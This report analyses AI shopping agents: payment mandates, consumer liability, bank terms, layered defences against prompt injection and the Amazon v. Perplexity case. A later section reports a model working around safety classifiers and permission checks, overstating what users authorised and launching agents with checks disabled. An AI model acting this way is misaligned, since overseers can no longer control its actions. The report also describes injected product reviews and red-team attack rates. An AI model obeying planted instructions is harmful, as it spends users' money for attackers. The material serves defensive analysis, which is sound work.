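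Like other credentials, the signature remains valid if a product review hijacks the agent, but it lets the shop connect complaints to one provider. In June, Visa (2026) announced a registry and scoring system for agents. A score based on a thousand purchases could reveal a careless agent that passes every identity check. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents.

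### Rules written for a person at the checkout

Without such signals, banks' fraud checks may block legitimate purchases by agents. FBT Gibbons explains that the networks divide payments into those a cardholder makes and those a shop initiates with permission the cardholder gave earlier, such as a monthly subscription. The overnight ink order fits neither group, because the cardholder is asleep and may never have dealt with the shop.

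3-D Secure, a common security check for online payments, makes this worse. It lets the bank that issued the card compare up to 150 details, such as the device and the way the customer types. An agent on a hosted computer doesn't type like a person, and it connects from a data centre. The bank may then send a code to the user's phone, and the order will fail if nobody enters it.

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's new framework for agents to 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's Core Rules now require an agent to pass an identity check under Visa's specifications and to pay with the token issued for it. Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents that April, so anyone handling a dispute had to reason from older rules about stored cards and authentication. Mastercard was instead setting its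 terms for agents through its products.

### Limits that travel with the payment

Mastercard's agent tokens replace the card number with one that only the chosen agent can use. The company also launched a virtual card for agents on 17 September 2026. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that users can cap spending, choose which retailers the agent may buy from, or require approval before checkout. A $40 cap would block the $60 cartridge even if the model had forgotten the limit. The bank never received that limit in the original ink purchase.

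Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records who authorised the agent and what they authorised it to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's wishes in signed documents called mandates. If the user is present, the shop signs the basket and the user approves it on a screen that the agent doesn't control. The resulting Checkout Mandate lists the goods and goes to the shop as evidence. A separate Payment Mandate can go to the card network and the issuer.

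For the overnight purchase, the agent restates what it thinks the user wants before the user goes to bed. The user confirms this, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs a mandate with conditions, such as a cartridge model and a maximum price of $40. The mandate stays open while the agent shops and closes when it finds a basket that meets the conditions. A shop that isn't sure it can meet them can require the user to return and confirm.

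A $200 gift card would break those conditions, so AP2 could protect the user even after a successful prompt injection. But an attacker could also steer the agent towards a poor $39 cartridge that meets them. And if the agent misread the printer model at the start, the user might sign conditions containing the wrong number without noticing, and AP2 would then enforce the mistake.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. A shop might pay the agent's provider to favour its $39 ink over another shop's at $33, and every signature would still be genuine. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and trade-offs, such as a ban on buying anything nonrefundable without asking the user. That would help with hotels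 and flights, but users may prefer to buy small items like ink themselves if they have to write long instructions for the agent first.

| System | What it can prove | A mistake it can block | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent sent this request for this customer | An impostor using the agent's name | A hijacked agent with a valid signature |
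| Mastercard's virtual card and Verifiable Intent | What the user authorised the agent to buy | A charge above the cap or at a barred shop | The wrong cartridge within the cap |
| Google's AP2 | The conditions or basket the user signed | A basket that breaks a signed condition | A preference the user never stated |
| Stripe and OpenAI's shared payment token | The shop and the total it may charge | Reuse at another shop or for a larger total | The wrong item in the approved basket |

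OpenAI still relies on a person to catch the last kind of mistake. Wagman reports that ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires approval for every purchase. Most shoppers may want that for now, since in a survey that Sataua cites, only 7% of American and British fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy within set conditions without their approval. But people can approve a purchase without reading the request, as they can with operating-system prompts.

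### When the agent buys the wrong ink

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a printer cartridge that costs $30 and to spend at most $40. The user gives the agent a card with a $100 cap and signs no detailed mandate. The agent buys a $60 cartridge for a similar printer model. The shop described the cartridge correctly and delivers it on time. The user authorised the agent to buy ink, but the agent bought a different cartridge from the one the user asked for.

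Under US law, the customer's liability depends partly on the kind of card. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days usually loses no more than $50. This limit covers only unauthorised transfers, which generally exclude those made by someone the customer gave access to the account. Under the regulation's official commentary, if a relative or co-worker with access goes beyond what the customer allowed, the customer is fully liable until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

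An AI agent looks a lot like that co-worker, but it isn't a person. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that no regulator or court has yet decided whether an agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access. FBT Gibbons considers a similar case, in which an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and thinks the purchase may well count as authorised. If so, the user would have no right to a refund under Regulation E.

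Credit cards fall under a different regulation, which also limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable for others to believe that the buyer had permission. A shop that receives a valid agent token has grounds for that belief, so the secret $40 instruction probably won't help the user.

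A credit-card customer can also dispute a charge for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. If the shop had wrongly listed the $60 cartridge as suitable for the user's printer, the user would have a good claim. Regulation E gives debit-card customers no equivalent right, but the networks' chargeback rules often do. Neither route helps much if the shop sent what the agent ordered. The user's best chance may then be the shop's ordinary returns policy.

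American Express offers its customers more than the law requires. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the company's Agent Purchase Protection, introduced in April 2026, as a commitment to back cardholders' purchases through registered agents. This protects the cardholder but doesn't settle what the shop loses when the dispute is about the agent's behaviour. Suresh, who wrote the article and works for the payments company Worldpay, says that fraud is reasonably well covered, because the issuer generally carries the loss when an agent uses a properly authenticated token, but that claims that the agent misunderstood are much less settled. Mastercard promises the same protections for agent purchases as for any other card purchase, but when *Fortune* asked who would pay if an agent exceeded its instructions, Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent and didn't name anyone.

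### Payments that nobody can reverse

Agents can also pay with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay this way during an ordinary exchange between programs. When the agent asks a website for something, the site replies with a price and a request for payment. The agent signs a stablecoin payment, which settles almost at once, and the site provides what the agent asked for.

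This is useful for buying one article or a few seconds of computing without opening an account. But as FBT Gibbons points out, x402 has no chargebacks. If the agent spends $60 on the wrong ink, the user can ask the shop for a refund but can't ask an issuer to take the money back. Some stablecoin companies can freeze tokens, but they usually do so after a request from the police or a court, which is of little use in a dispute over a small purchase. The GENIUS Act, a US law signed in July 2025, sets rules for the reserves behind stablecoins but doesn't create a way to dispute purchases.

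Spending limits set beforehand still work. A digital wallet could decline to sign any payment above $40, just as Mastercard's card can decline a charge. The limit matters more without chargebacks, because it may be the user's only protection against a shop that takes the money and disappears.

### The EU and the UK

The ink buyer has a simpler remedy in the EU and the UK, where consumers who buy goods online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The user could return the unopened cartridge whether the model misread the request, the user gave a vague instruction or the shop's page was confusing. The user may have to pay the return postage. This right doesn't cover most hotel bookings or flights for particular dates, so it wouldn't help a user whose agent had booked a holiday for the wrong weekend.

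Payment law in both places also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, but an authorised agent's mistake raises much the same difficulty as in the United States. British law makes credit-card companies jointly liable with the shop only if the item costs more than £100 and the shop has broken the contract or misrepresented the item. This rule doesn't cover the $60 cartridge, because it costs too little and the shop did neither of these things.

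Suresh warns that European security rules, as written, can also prevent an agent's purchase from going through. Banks must usually check a customer's identity with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the customer's approval to the amount and the shop. A user who has to wake up and approve the exact basket is better protected than one with a $100 virtual card, but gets less help from the agent.

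| Payment method | If a thief uses it | If the user's agent buys the wrong ink |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | At most $50 by law, and usually nothing under network rules | Probably the user's loss, unless the shop accepts a return |
| US debit card | $50 if reported promptly, more if reported late; usually nothing under network rules | Probably the user's loss, unless the shop accepts a return |
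| Stablecoin through x402 | No right to reverse the payment | The user's loss, unless the shop gives a refund |
| EU or UK card | The bank usually refunds all but the first €50 or £35, and often everything | The user can usually return the ink within 14 days of delivery |

### Banks pass the risk to customers

Several American banks responded to the uncertainty in autumn 2026 by changing their terms for customers whose agents log in to their accounts. Wells Fargo announced in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* that from 24 November it may treat requests made through another company's AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Colliander reports that the customer is also responsible when the agent exceeds its permission. The customer must withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof of the withdrawal and show it to the bank on request.

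That duty follows from Regulation E, under which customers remain liable for transfers by someone with access until the bank is notified that the access has ended. Suppose a user cancels the agent's permission in the agent provider's app at 9:00, the agent moves money at 9:05, and the bank gets the message at noon. The user acted sensibly but might still bear the loss. Wells Fargo's explanation, according to Colliander, is that customers can cancel an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it.

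JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October. The bank doesn't allow third parties to log in with a customer's details, and a customer who gives an AI access anyway accepts all the risks and losses. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging in, while Bank of America is limiting them until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise.

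These banks have a real security problem, because an agent logging in with a customer's password looks much like a thief doing the same. They also have money at stake. Albu notes that they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, and Colliander points out that Citi's new terms exempt its own agents. Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms disclaim responsibility only as far as the law allows, so a court could still overrule part of those disclaimers.

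An agent that pays for ink with a network token doesn't need to log in to the user's bank account. Tokens could therefore let the agent shop without access to the user's savings, which is much better than giving it the bank password.

### Should the AI provider pay?

In November, an enforcement attorney from New York directly challenged the banks' answer, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the discussion, which took place at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks.

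There is a good economic case for this. The provider receives the $40 instruction and sees each action before it happens, while the bank may see only a $60 charge. The provider can also learn from thousands of orders. Suppose its agent makes a million purchases a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, at a cost of $30 each. The total loss is $150,000, or 15 cents a purchase. The provider could add that to its price, or it could spend $50,000 on better checks that prevent half the mistakes, which would reduce losses by $75,000. Users who bore their own losses could not install those checks.

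But an agent can follow a user's instructions and still go beyond what the user had in mind. A user who asks for "cheap ink" and receives a $35 cartridge may be disappointed, but it would be odd to make the provider pay. If the shop misdescribed the cartridge, the shop should pay. Suresh also expects some customers to claim falsely that their agent went rogue. If providers had to refund everyone who complained, they would have to raise prices, demand approval for every order or refuse customers who complained often.

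Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears the loss, by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and cites the chip liability shift as a precedent. A similar rule for agents could put the loss on the provider if its agent broke a signed price limit, or if the provider hadn't offered users a way to sign one. A shop would bear the loss if it ignored a mandate it had received, and the user would bear it if the purchase met every condition in the mandate.

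This would work well for prices and cartridge numbers, which a bank can check as easily as whether a shop had a chip reader, but badly for "a good hotel", because two honest people could disagree about what the mandate allows. A liability rule could still settle the easy cases cheaply and leave the others to courts or arbitrators.

The networks would also need a way to bind agent providers, since their main contracts are with banks. They could issue payment tokens only to providers that agreed to cover certain losses, but this would add to the considerable power they already have over lawful businesses. They haven't done so yet. Suresh says that no liability shift for agents exists, though EMVCo, the body that maintains the chip-card specifications, has set up a task force on agents' payments. Wagman doubts that the companies writing the new protocols will decide by themselves who bears the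 losses, because each would prefer someone else to take them. If Wagman is right, a legislator or regulator may have to set the default.

### Harms that involve no payment

Even a perfect payment system would miss a lot of what agents do, because much of it doesn't involve a payment. The coding agent published its attack on a software maintainer without buying anything, and other agents broke into Hugging Face without needing a card. A bank also wouldn't have noticed when Operator sent an email to the wrong person or put the wrong date on a medication reminder.

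Blocking a payment may also come too late to prevent harm. The agent in the Davos case agreed to the sponsorship before its user had paid anything. A card network could have declined the charge when the bill came, but the organisers would still have had an agreement and a reason to be angry. A bank that blocks a payment to a fake Walmart store can save the user the price of the watch, but by then the store has the user's name, address and card number.

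## How much harm each layer stops

A spending cap, a browser check and a well-trained model can each stop a hijacked agent from buying a $200 gift card, but not equally often. Prompt injection is the best-measured risk, because developers now publish how often test attacks succeed against their models. Browser makers, phone makers and card networks publish almost no such figures, so any comparison has to combine good figures for models with rough estimates for platforms.

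### How often models obey planted instructions

Anthropic published the most detailed results in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. In each test, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, and the tester counts how often the agent obeys it. Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November with its own system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

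| Where the agent worked | Attacker | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, software tools and computer use | Attacks from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company | 1 or 15 | 0.1% within one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
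| Coding | A stronger version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use, by mouse and keyboard | Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once for the competition attacks, and the share of all attempts that succeeded for the other tests. The safeguards are probes that inspect what the agent has read before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic also turned on auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These safeguards are outside the model but run in Anthropic's own software, so they are not platform controls.

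The results depend heavily on the attacker. In the same 40 coding scenarios, one version of Shade succeeded in 9% of its attempts and a better-trained version in 57%. Anthropic considers the stronger version a stress test, because it had practised on the test scenarios. Someone who posts a hostile product review usually doesn't know how the victim's agent is set up, and repeated attempts might expose them. But a single line that works can hijack every vulnerable agent that reads the review.

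The 0% in the browser test is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. The test also covered only 110 scenarios, so the true attack success rate in similar scenarios could be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

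One of Anthropic's other safeguards made hijacking easier. When a classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves dangerous cybersecurity work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Some of those led to successful attacks, while none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered did. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the classifier chose which requests to divert. Still, an agent built on Fable 5.1 also has some of Opus 4.8's weaknesses.

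The clearest improvement over the year was in computer use. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September, Shade could break Fable 5.1 within 200 attempts in only 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%. In coding, attacks became more successful. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in February, but the stronger version of Shade broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. The attacker had improved and an older model was answering many of the requests, so this doesn't show that the models got worse at coding safely.

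OpenAI's models also resist attacks in the user's own messages better than attacks in outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. If 2.87% of indirect attempts succeeded and attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 25% of the time.

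OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so these rates can't show whose model is safer. Gray Swan's benchmark allows a rough comparison. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 1.0% chance of breaking Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance of breaking Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from any other developer. For most of the rest, the chance was between 24% and 53%. Those models may or may not have had extra safeguards. A browser maker has to deal with agents built on any of these models.

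Models are less reliable at refusing their own users. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. When Anthropic tested it without the extra safeguards it adds in its products, it refused 90.3% of malicious requests in a coding test and 85.7% of harmful computer-use tasks. Neither test was about stolen cards, but the results suggest that a bank's own checks remain valuable even if the thief's agent runs on a leading model.

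### Designs that limit a hijacked agent

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, doubt that more training will solve the problem. They compare prompt injection to memory corruption, an older attack in which an outsider's data overwrites memory a program relies on. Programmers have spent decades patching such flaws in C and C++ programs, yet memory-safety errors still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Languages such as Rust avoid most of these errors by design. Any input to a language model can similarly act as a command, and new attacks are much easier to invent than new defences.

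The fall in successful computer-use attacks suggests that developers can make real progress without such a redesign. But the results from the stronger Shade support Williams-King and colleagues, since better attacks made a fairly robust coding agent look weak again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing across 12 published defences. Attacks adapted to each defence beat all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

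*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Its system, CaMeL, limits what a fooled model can do. For the ink order, a planning model would receive only the user's request and write a short program to find a compatible cartridge, read its price, and buy it if it costs at most $40. A second model would read the shop's pages and fill in details such as the price, but couldn't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI, would run the program.

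The hidden line in the product review would reach only the model that reads pages. That model can't buy anything, and the program has no step for buying a gift card. The interpreter also labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it. If the program were about to send the user's address to an unfamiliar site, a fixed policy could stop it or ask the user first.

CaMeL can't guarantee that the user gets the right ink. A misleading page could still cause the reading model to report that a $39 cartridge fits the printer when it doesn't, and the program would buy it. CaMeL also works badly when the plan depends on what the agent finds. If a user tells an agent to do whatever the landlord asks for in his latest email, the planning model can't write the program without seeing the email.

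Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat systems, and 629 attack test cases. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model developers charge for. The proof covers only what CaMeL's security policies forbid, so someone still has to write good policies.

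Later designs try to make this approach more flexible. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also labels data and uses fixed code to check actions, but its planner can choose each step as it goes, with untrusted text hidden from it where possible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for agents that operate a screen, in which the planner writes the whole plan in advance, including branches for what might appear. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also change what was on the screen to make the agent take the wrong branch.

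Strict confinement therefore makes agents only slightly less useful with AgentDojo's simulated tools, but much less useful on a real screen, where shopping agents often work. It also requires the user's request and a list of the agent's tools. The agent provider has both, a bank has neither, and a browser maker usually has them only for its own agent, as Google does in Chrome. The best evidence for confining agents from outside the model therefore mainly supports requiring agent providers to do it.

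### How much agent work passes through platforms

How much harm a platform can prevent also depends on how much of agents' work it covers. The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, sorts its 30 agents into 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows. These are counts of products, and one popular browser agent may do more work than ten obscure business agents. A chat application may also use a browser that its provider hosts, as ChatGPT Agent does.

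Much agent work seems to happen outside consumer browsers. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic classified nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. About half were for software engineering, which mostly takes place in code editors, in terminals and on servers. Many of the rest probably used direct connections to business software. The sample covers only Anthropic's API, so it leaves out agents on other companies' models and gives little idea of how much people use agents to shop.

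*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), by Perplexity and a Harvard researcher, reports that productivity and research made up 57% of requests to Perplexity's own agents. The study covers only Perplexity's users, so it shows what people do with a browser agent but not how many people use one instead of another kind of agent.

The best public figure on the use of open-weight models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the text that went through it, counting chatbots as well as agents. The share elsewhere is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen to try cheap models. But neither OpenRouter nor anyone else has data on the open-weight models people run on their own computers.

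| Platform | Rough coverage of agents' actions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer browsers | Perhaps 10–30% of all actions, and more of consumer shopping | Coding, hosted browsers and direct connections |
| Consumer operating systems | Probably more than browsers, since they also run local coding agents | Agents on providers' servers |
| App stores | Unknown; a store can remove an agent's app but doesn't handle its actions | Websites and business software |
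| Card networks | Most purchases by card, but few other actions | Messages, files, code and other ways to pay |

The range for browsers is a guess. It fits the mix of products in the index and the large share of coding in Anthropic's data, but no company publishes a count of agents' actions by route. The figures are also up to a year old, and agents are changing quickly. None of the figures include experiments inside AI companies, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

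For safety, the share of harmful actions that a layer covers matters more than the share of all actions. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. Agents might, for example, take 1,000 actions, 300 of them through a browser. If 10 of the 1,000 could cause a serious loss, and 8 of those are purchases in the browser, the browser covers 30% of all actions but 80% of the dangerous ones. If an agent deletes files on a company's server, the browser might cover none of its dangerous actions.

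### Combining the model and the platform

A simple formula combines these measurements. If a model resists a share m of attacks, a platform covers a share c of the agent's actions, and the platform blocks a share p of the harmful actions it covers, then the share of attacks that succeed is:

(1 − m)(1 − cp)

Suppose a model is attacked 1,000 times and resists 95% of the attacks. The other 50 lead it to attempt a harmful action. If the platform handles 60% of actions, it sees 30 of those 50, and if it blocks 90% of those, it stops 27. The remaining three succeed, as do the 20 that never passed through the platform, for a total of 23, or 2.3% of all attacks.

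| Case | m | c | p | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.3% |
| The platform blocks every harmful action it covers | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.0% |
| The platform covers more actions | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95% |
| The model resists more attacks | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.92% |
| The platform covers few actions | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.1% |
| The model has no resistance | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 46% |

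Perfect blocking barely helps in this example, because most of the remaining successful attacks come through a route the platform doesn't cover. Raising coverage to 90% would more than halve the number of successful attacks, even if the platform blocked the same share of what it handled. Lawmakers could raise coverage by giving every browser maker the same duty, or by requiring similar checks in hosted browsers. Improving the model from 95% to 98% would help about as much, and would work on every route.

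The platform stops 54% of the attacks that get past the model, regardless of the model's quality, but many more get past a weak model. Out of 1,000 attacks, the platform would stop 27 if the model resists 95% of them, and 270 if it resists half. Requiring platforms to enforce safety is therefore most useful for agents built on weaker models, including open-weight models whose safety training has been removed.

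### When both layers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the platform catches attacks that fooled the model as often as it catches any others. That may be wrong, because an attack subtle enough to fool one AI model may well fool another. In the starting example, the platform blocks 27 of the 30 harmful actions it handles. If it blocked only half of those actions because it missed many of the same attacks as the model, 35 of the 1,000 attacks would succeed instead of 23.

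Anthropic's tests contain a good example of this. The company writes in its card that an attack would have to defeat both the injection probes and the action classifier "independently". An attack does have to get past both, but their failures may still be correlated, and so may those of the probes and the model behind them. Against Claude Opus 5, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without the probes and 18.21% with them, so the probes removed 80% of the successes. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 19.47% of attempts without the probes and 15.76% with them, so the probes removed only 19%. If they had removed 80% there too, the success rate would have been about 4%.

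A likely explanation is that Sonnet 5 and the probes were stopping many of the same attacks. Another is that the probes, for some separate reason, are bad at catching the kinds of attack that work on Sonnet 5. Either way, multiplying the two success rates would have made the combined defence look four times as good as it was. A single value of p also can't describe how well a safeguard works in every setting. The probes removed most of the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 but made no difference in computer use, where only two attempts had succeeded.

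A model can also undermine the outer layer directly. Anthropic reports that, during internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These incidents occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. But when a model bypasses a safeguard, the model's failure causes the safeguard's failure, so the two are not independent.

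Safeguards that don't interpret text are less exposed to this problem. A bank that enforces a $40 cap doesn't read product reviews, so a misleading review can't cause it to approve $200. It makes different mistakes from the model, such as rejecting a $42 cartridge that the user would happily have bought or approving a useless one for $39. CaMeL's interpreter has a similar advantage, but Chrome's critic does not, because it is a Gemini model checking another one.

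### Measurements that would settle the comparison

The most useful experiment would test four versions of an agent on the same tasks: one with neither defence, one with a model trained to resist injections, one with platform controls, and one with both. Model developers could supply the model as it was before injection training. Attackers would need time to adapt to each version, as Shade's developers did with their coding scenarios.

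If attacks succeeded 40% of the time with neither defence, 10% with training alone and 12% with the platform alone, then two independent defences would together cut the rate to 3%. A measured rate near 3% would justify using both, while a rate of 9% would show that the platform added little to a well-trained model and would leave a regulator with a much weaker case for requiring both. Repeating the experiment with weaker models would show whether more of the effort should go into the platform for those models.

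The researchers should also run ordinary tasks through all four versions, as in tests of Chrome's agent, and record what each version costs to run. They should report stolen-card tests and ordinary shopping mistakes each on their own, because a model's resistance to planted instructions is weak evidence that it will refuse a thief or buy the right cartridge.

Measuring coverage requires records from the companies. Every few months, agent providers could publish how many actions their agents took in users' browsers, in hosted browsers, through direct connections and on users' own computers. They could report purchases, messages and deletions separately, since these can do more damage than reading a page. An outside auditor could check the counts against a random sample of logs. The counts would still leave out private use of open-weight models, though surveys and download counts might give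 a rough estimate of its size.

Laboratory tests may also misrepresent how agents behave in ordinary use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, signs inside the model linked a belief that it was being tested to a choice it made. Those audits didn't test prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic has barely estimated how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could check how agents behave in ordinary use by placing harmless test instructions on their own ordinary-looking websites and counting how many volunteers' agents obeyed them. Banks and shops could also report how often customers dispute each agent's purchases, broken down by browser and by whether the payment carried a signed limit.

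## Platform enforcement and competition

Google could use Chrome to police other companies' shopping agents, and it has its own shopping agent. Apple and Microsoft are in a similar position with their operating systems. A duty to stop harmful agents would make these companies judge their competitors' products.

Suppose a rival's agent makes a million purchases a month in a company's browser, saving users a dollar's worth of time on each, or $1 million in total. Outsiders hijack 100 of the purchases, and each hijacking does $200 of harm, or $20,000 in total. If the company blocks the agent, users make 700,000 of the purchases by hand and the other 300,000 through the company's own agent, which is just as safe and earns a 30-cent commission on each. The block prevents 70 hijackings, which would have done $14,000 of harm, but users lose $700,000 worth of time and the company collects $90,000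 in commissions.

If the browser maker were liable for every hijacking, blocking the rival would save it another $14,000. That is small beside the $90,000, so liability would hardly change its incentive to block the rival. But the company could then say that it blocked the rival because the law required caution, and an outsider without its records would struggle to show that it had another motive.

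A duty to enforce agent safety also has fixed costs. If testing agents costs every browser maker $5 million a year, that is one cent per user for a browser with 500 million users and $5 per user for one with a million. The smaller browser might have to ban agents, even if its owner had no agent of its own to protect from competition.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the best publicly documented case of a company defending its block on another company's agent. Amazon is the site the agent visits, not a platform like a browser or operating system. But it has its own shopping agents and sells advertising that a rival's agent can ignore.

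Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in 2025. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), when a user asks for ink on Amazon, Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products on its site, and it repeated this afterwards.

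The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short piece of text a browser sends to tell a website what kind of program it is. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon alleged that Comet falsely identified itself as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Comet was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, and that several security researchers had confirmed the risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce those risks, and that Perplexity had addressed them anyway.

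Both companies also had commercial reasons to fight. Amazon said that the assistant might not pick the best price, delivery method or product, which would make shopping on Amazon worse. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, so an agent that ignores sponsored listings threatens a large business. Perplexity told the court that it could lose its "first-mover advantage" in AI-assisted shopping under an injunction (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*).

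Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026, though she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Her preliminary injunction, which was to apply while the case continued, barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems. According to eWeek, the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

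### Why the appeals court lifted the injunction

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and Judge Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser is neither, so the court treated it as a tool and asked whether Perplexity had used it to access Amazon's computers.

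The court's answer depended on how Comet is built. It took its technical description from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, joined. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that computer and send instructions back. The court therefore concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

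Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Judge Smith answered that the court in that case had assumed access and analyzed permission. Perplexity relied on a case about a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to its users. The court thought Comet's assistant did more than that, so neither case settled the matter.

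The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute. On Amazon's reading, a customer who asked Comet to buy ink might have been helping Perplexity commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted that.

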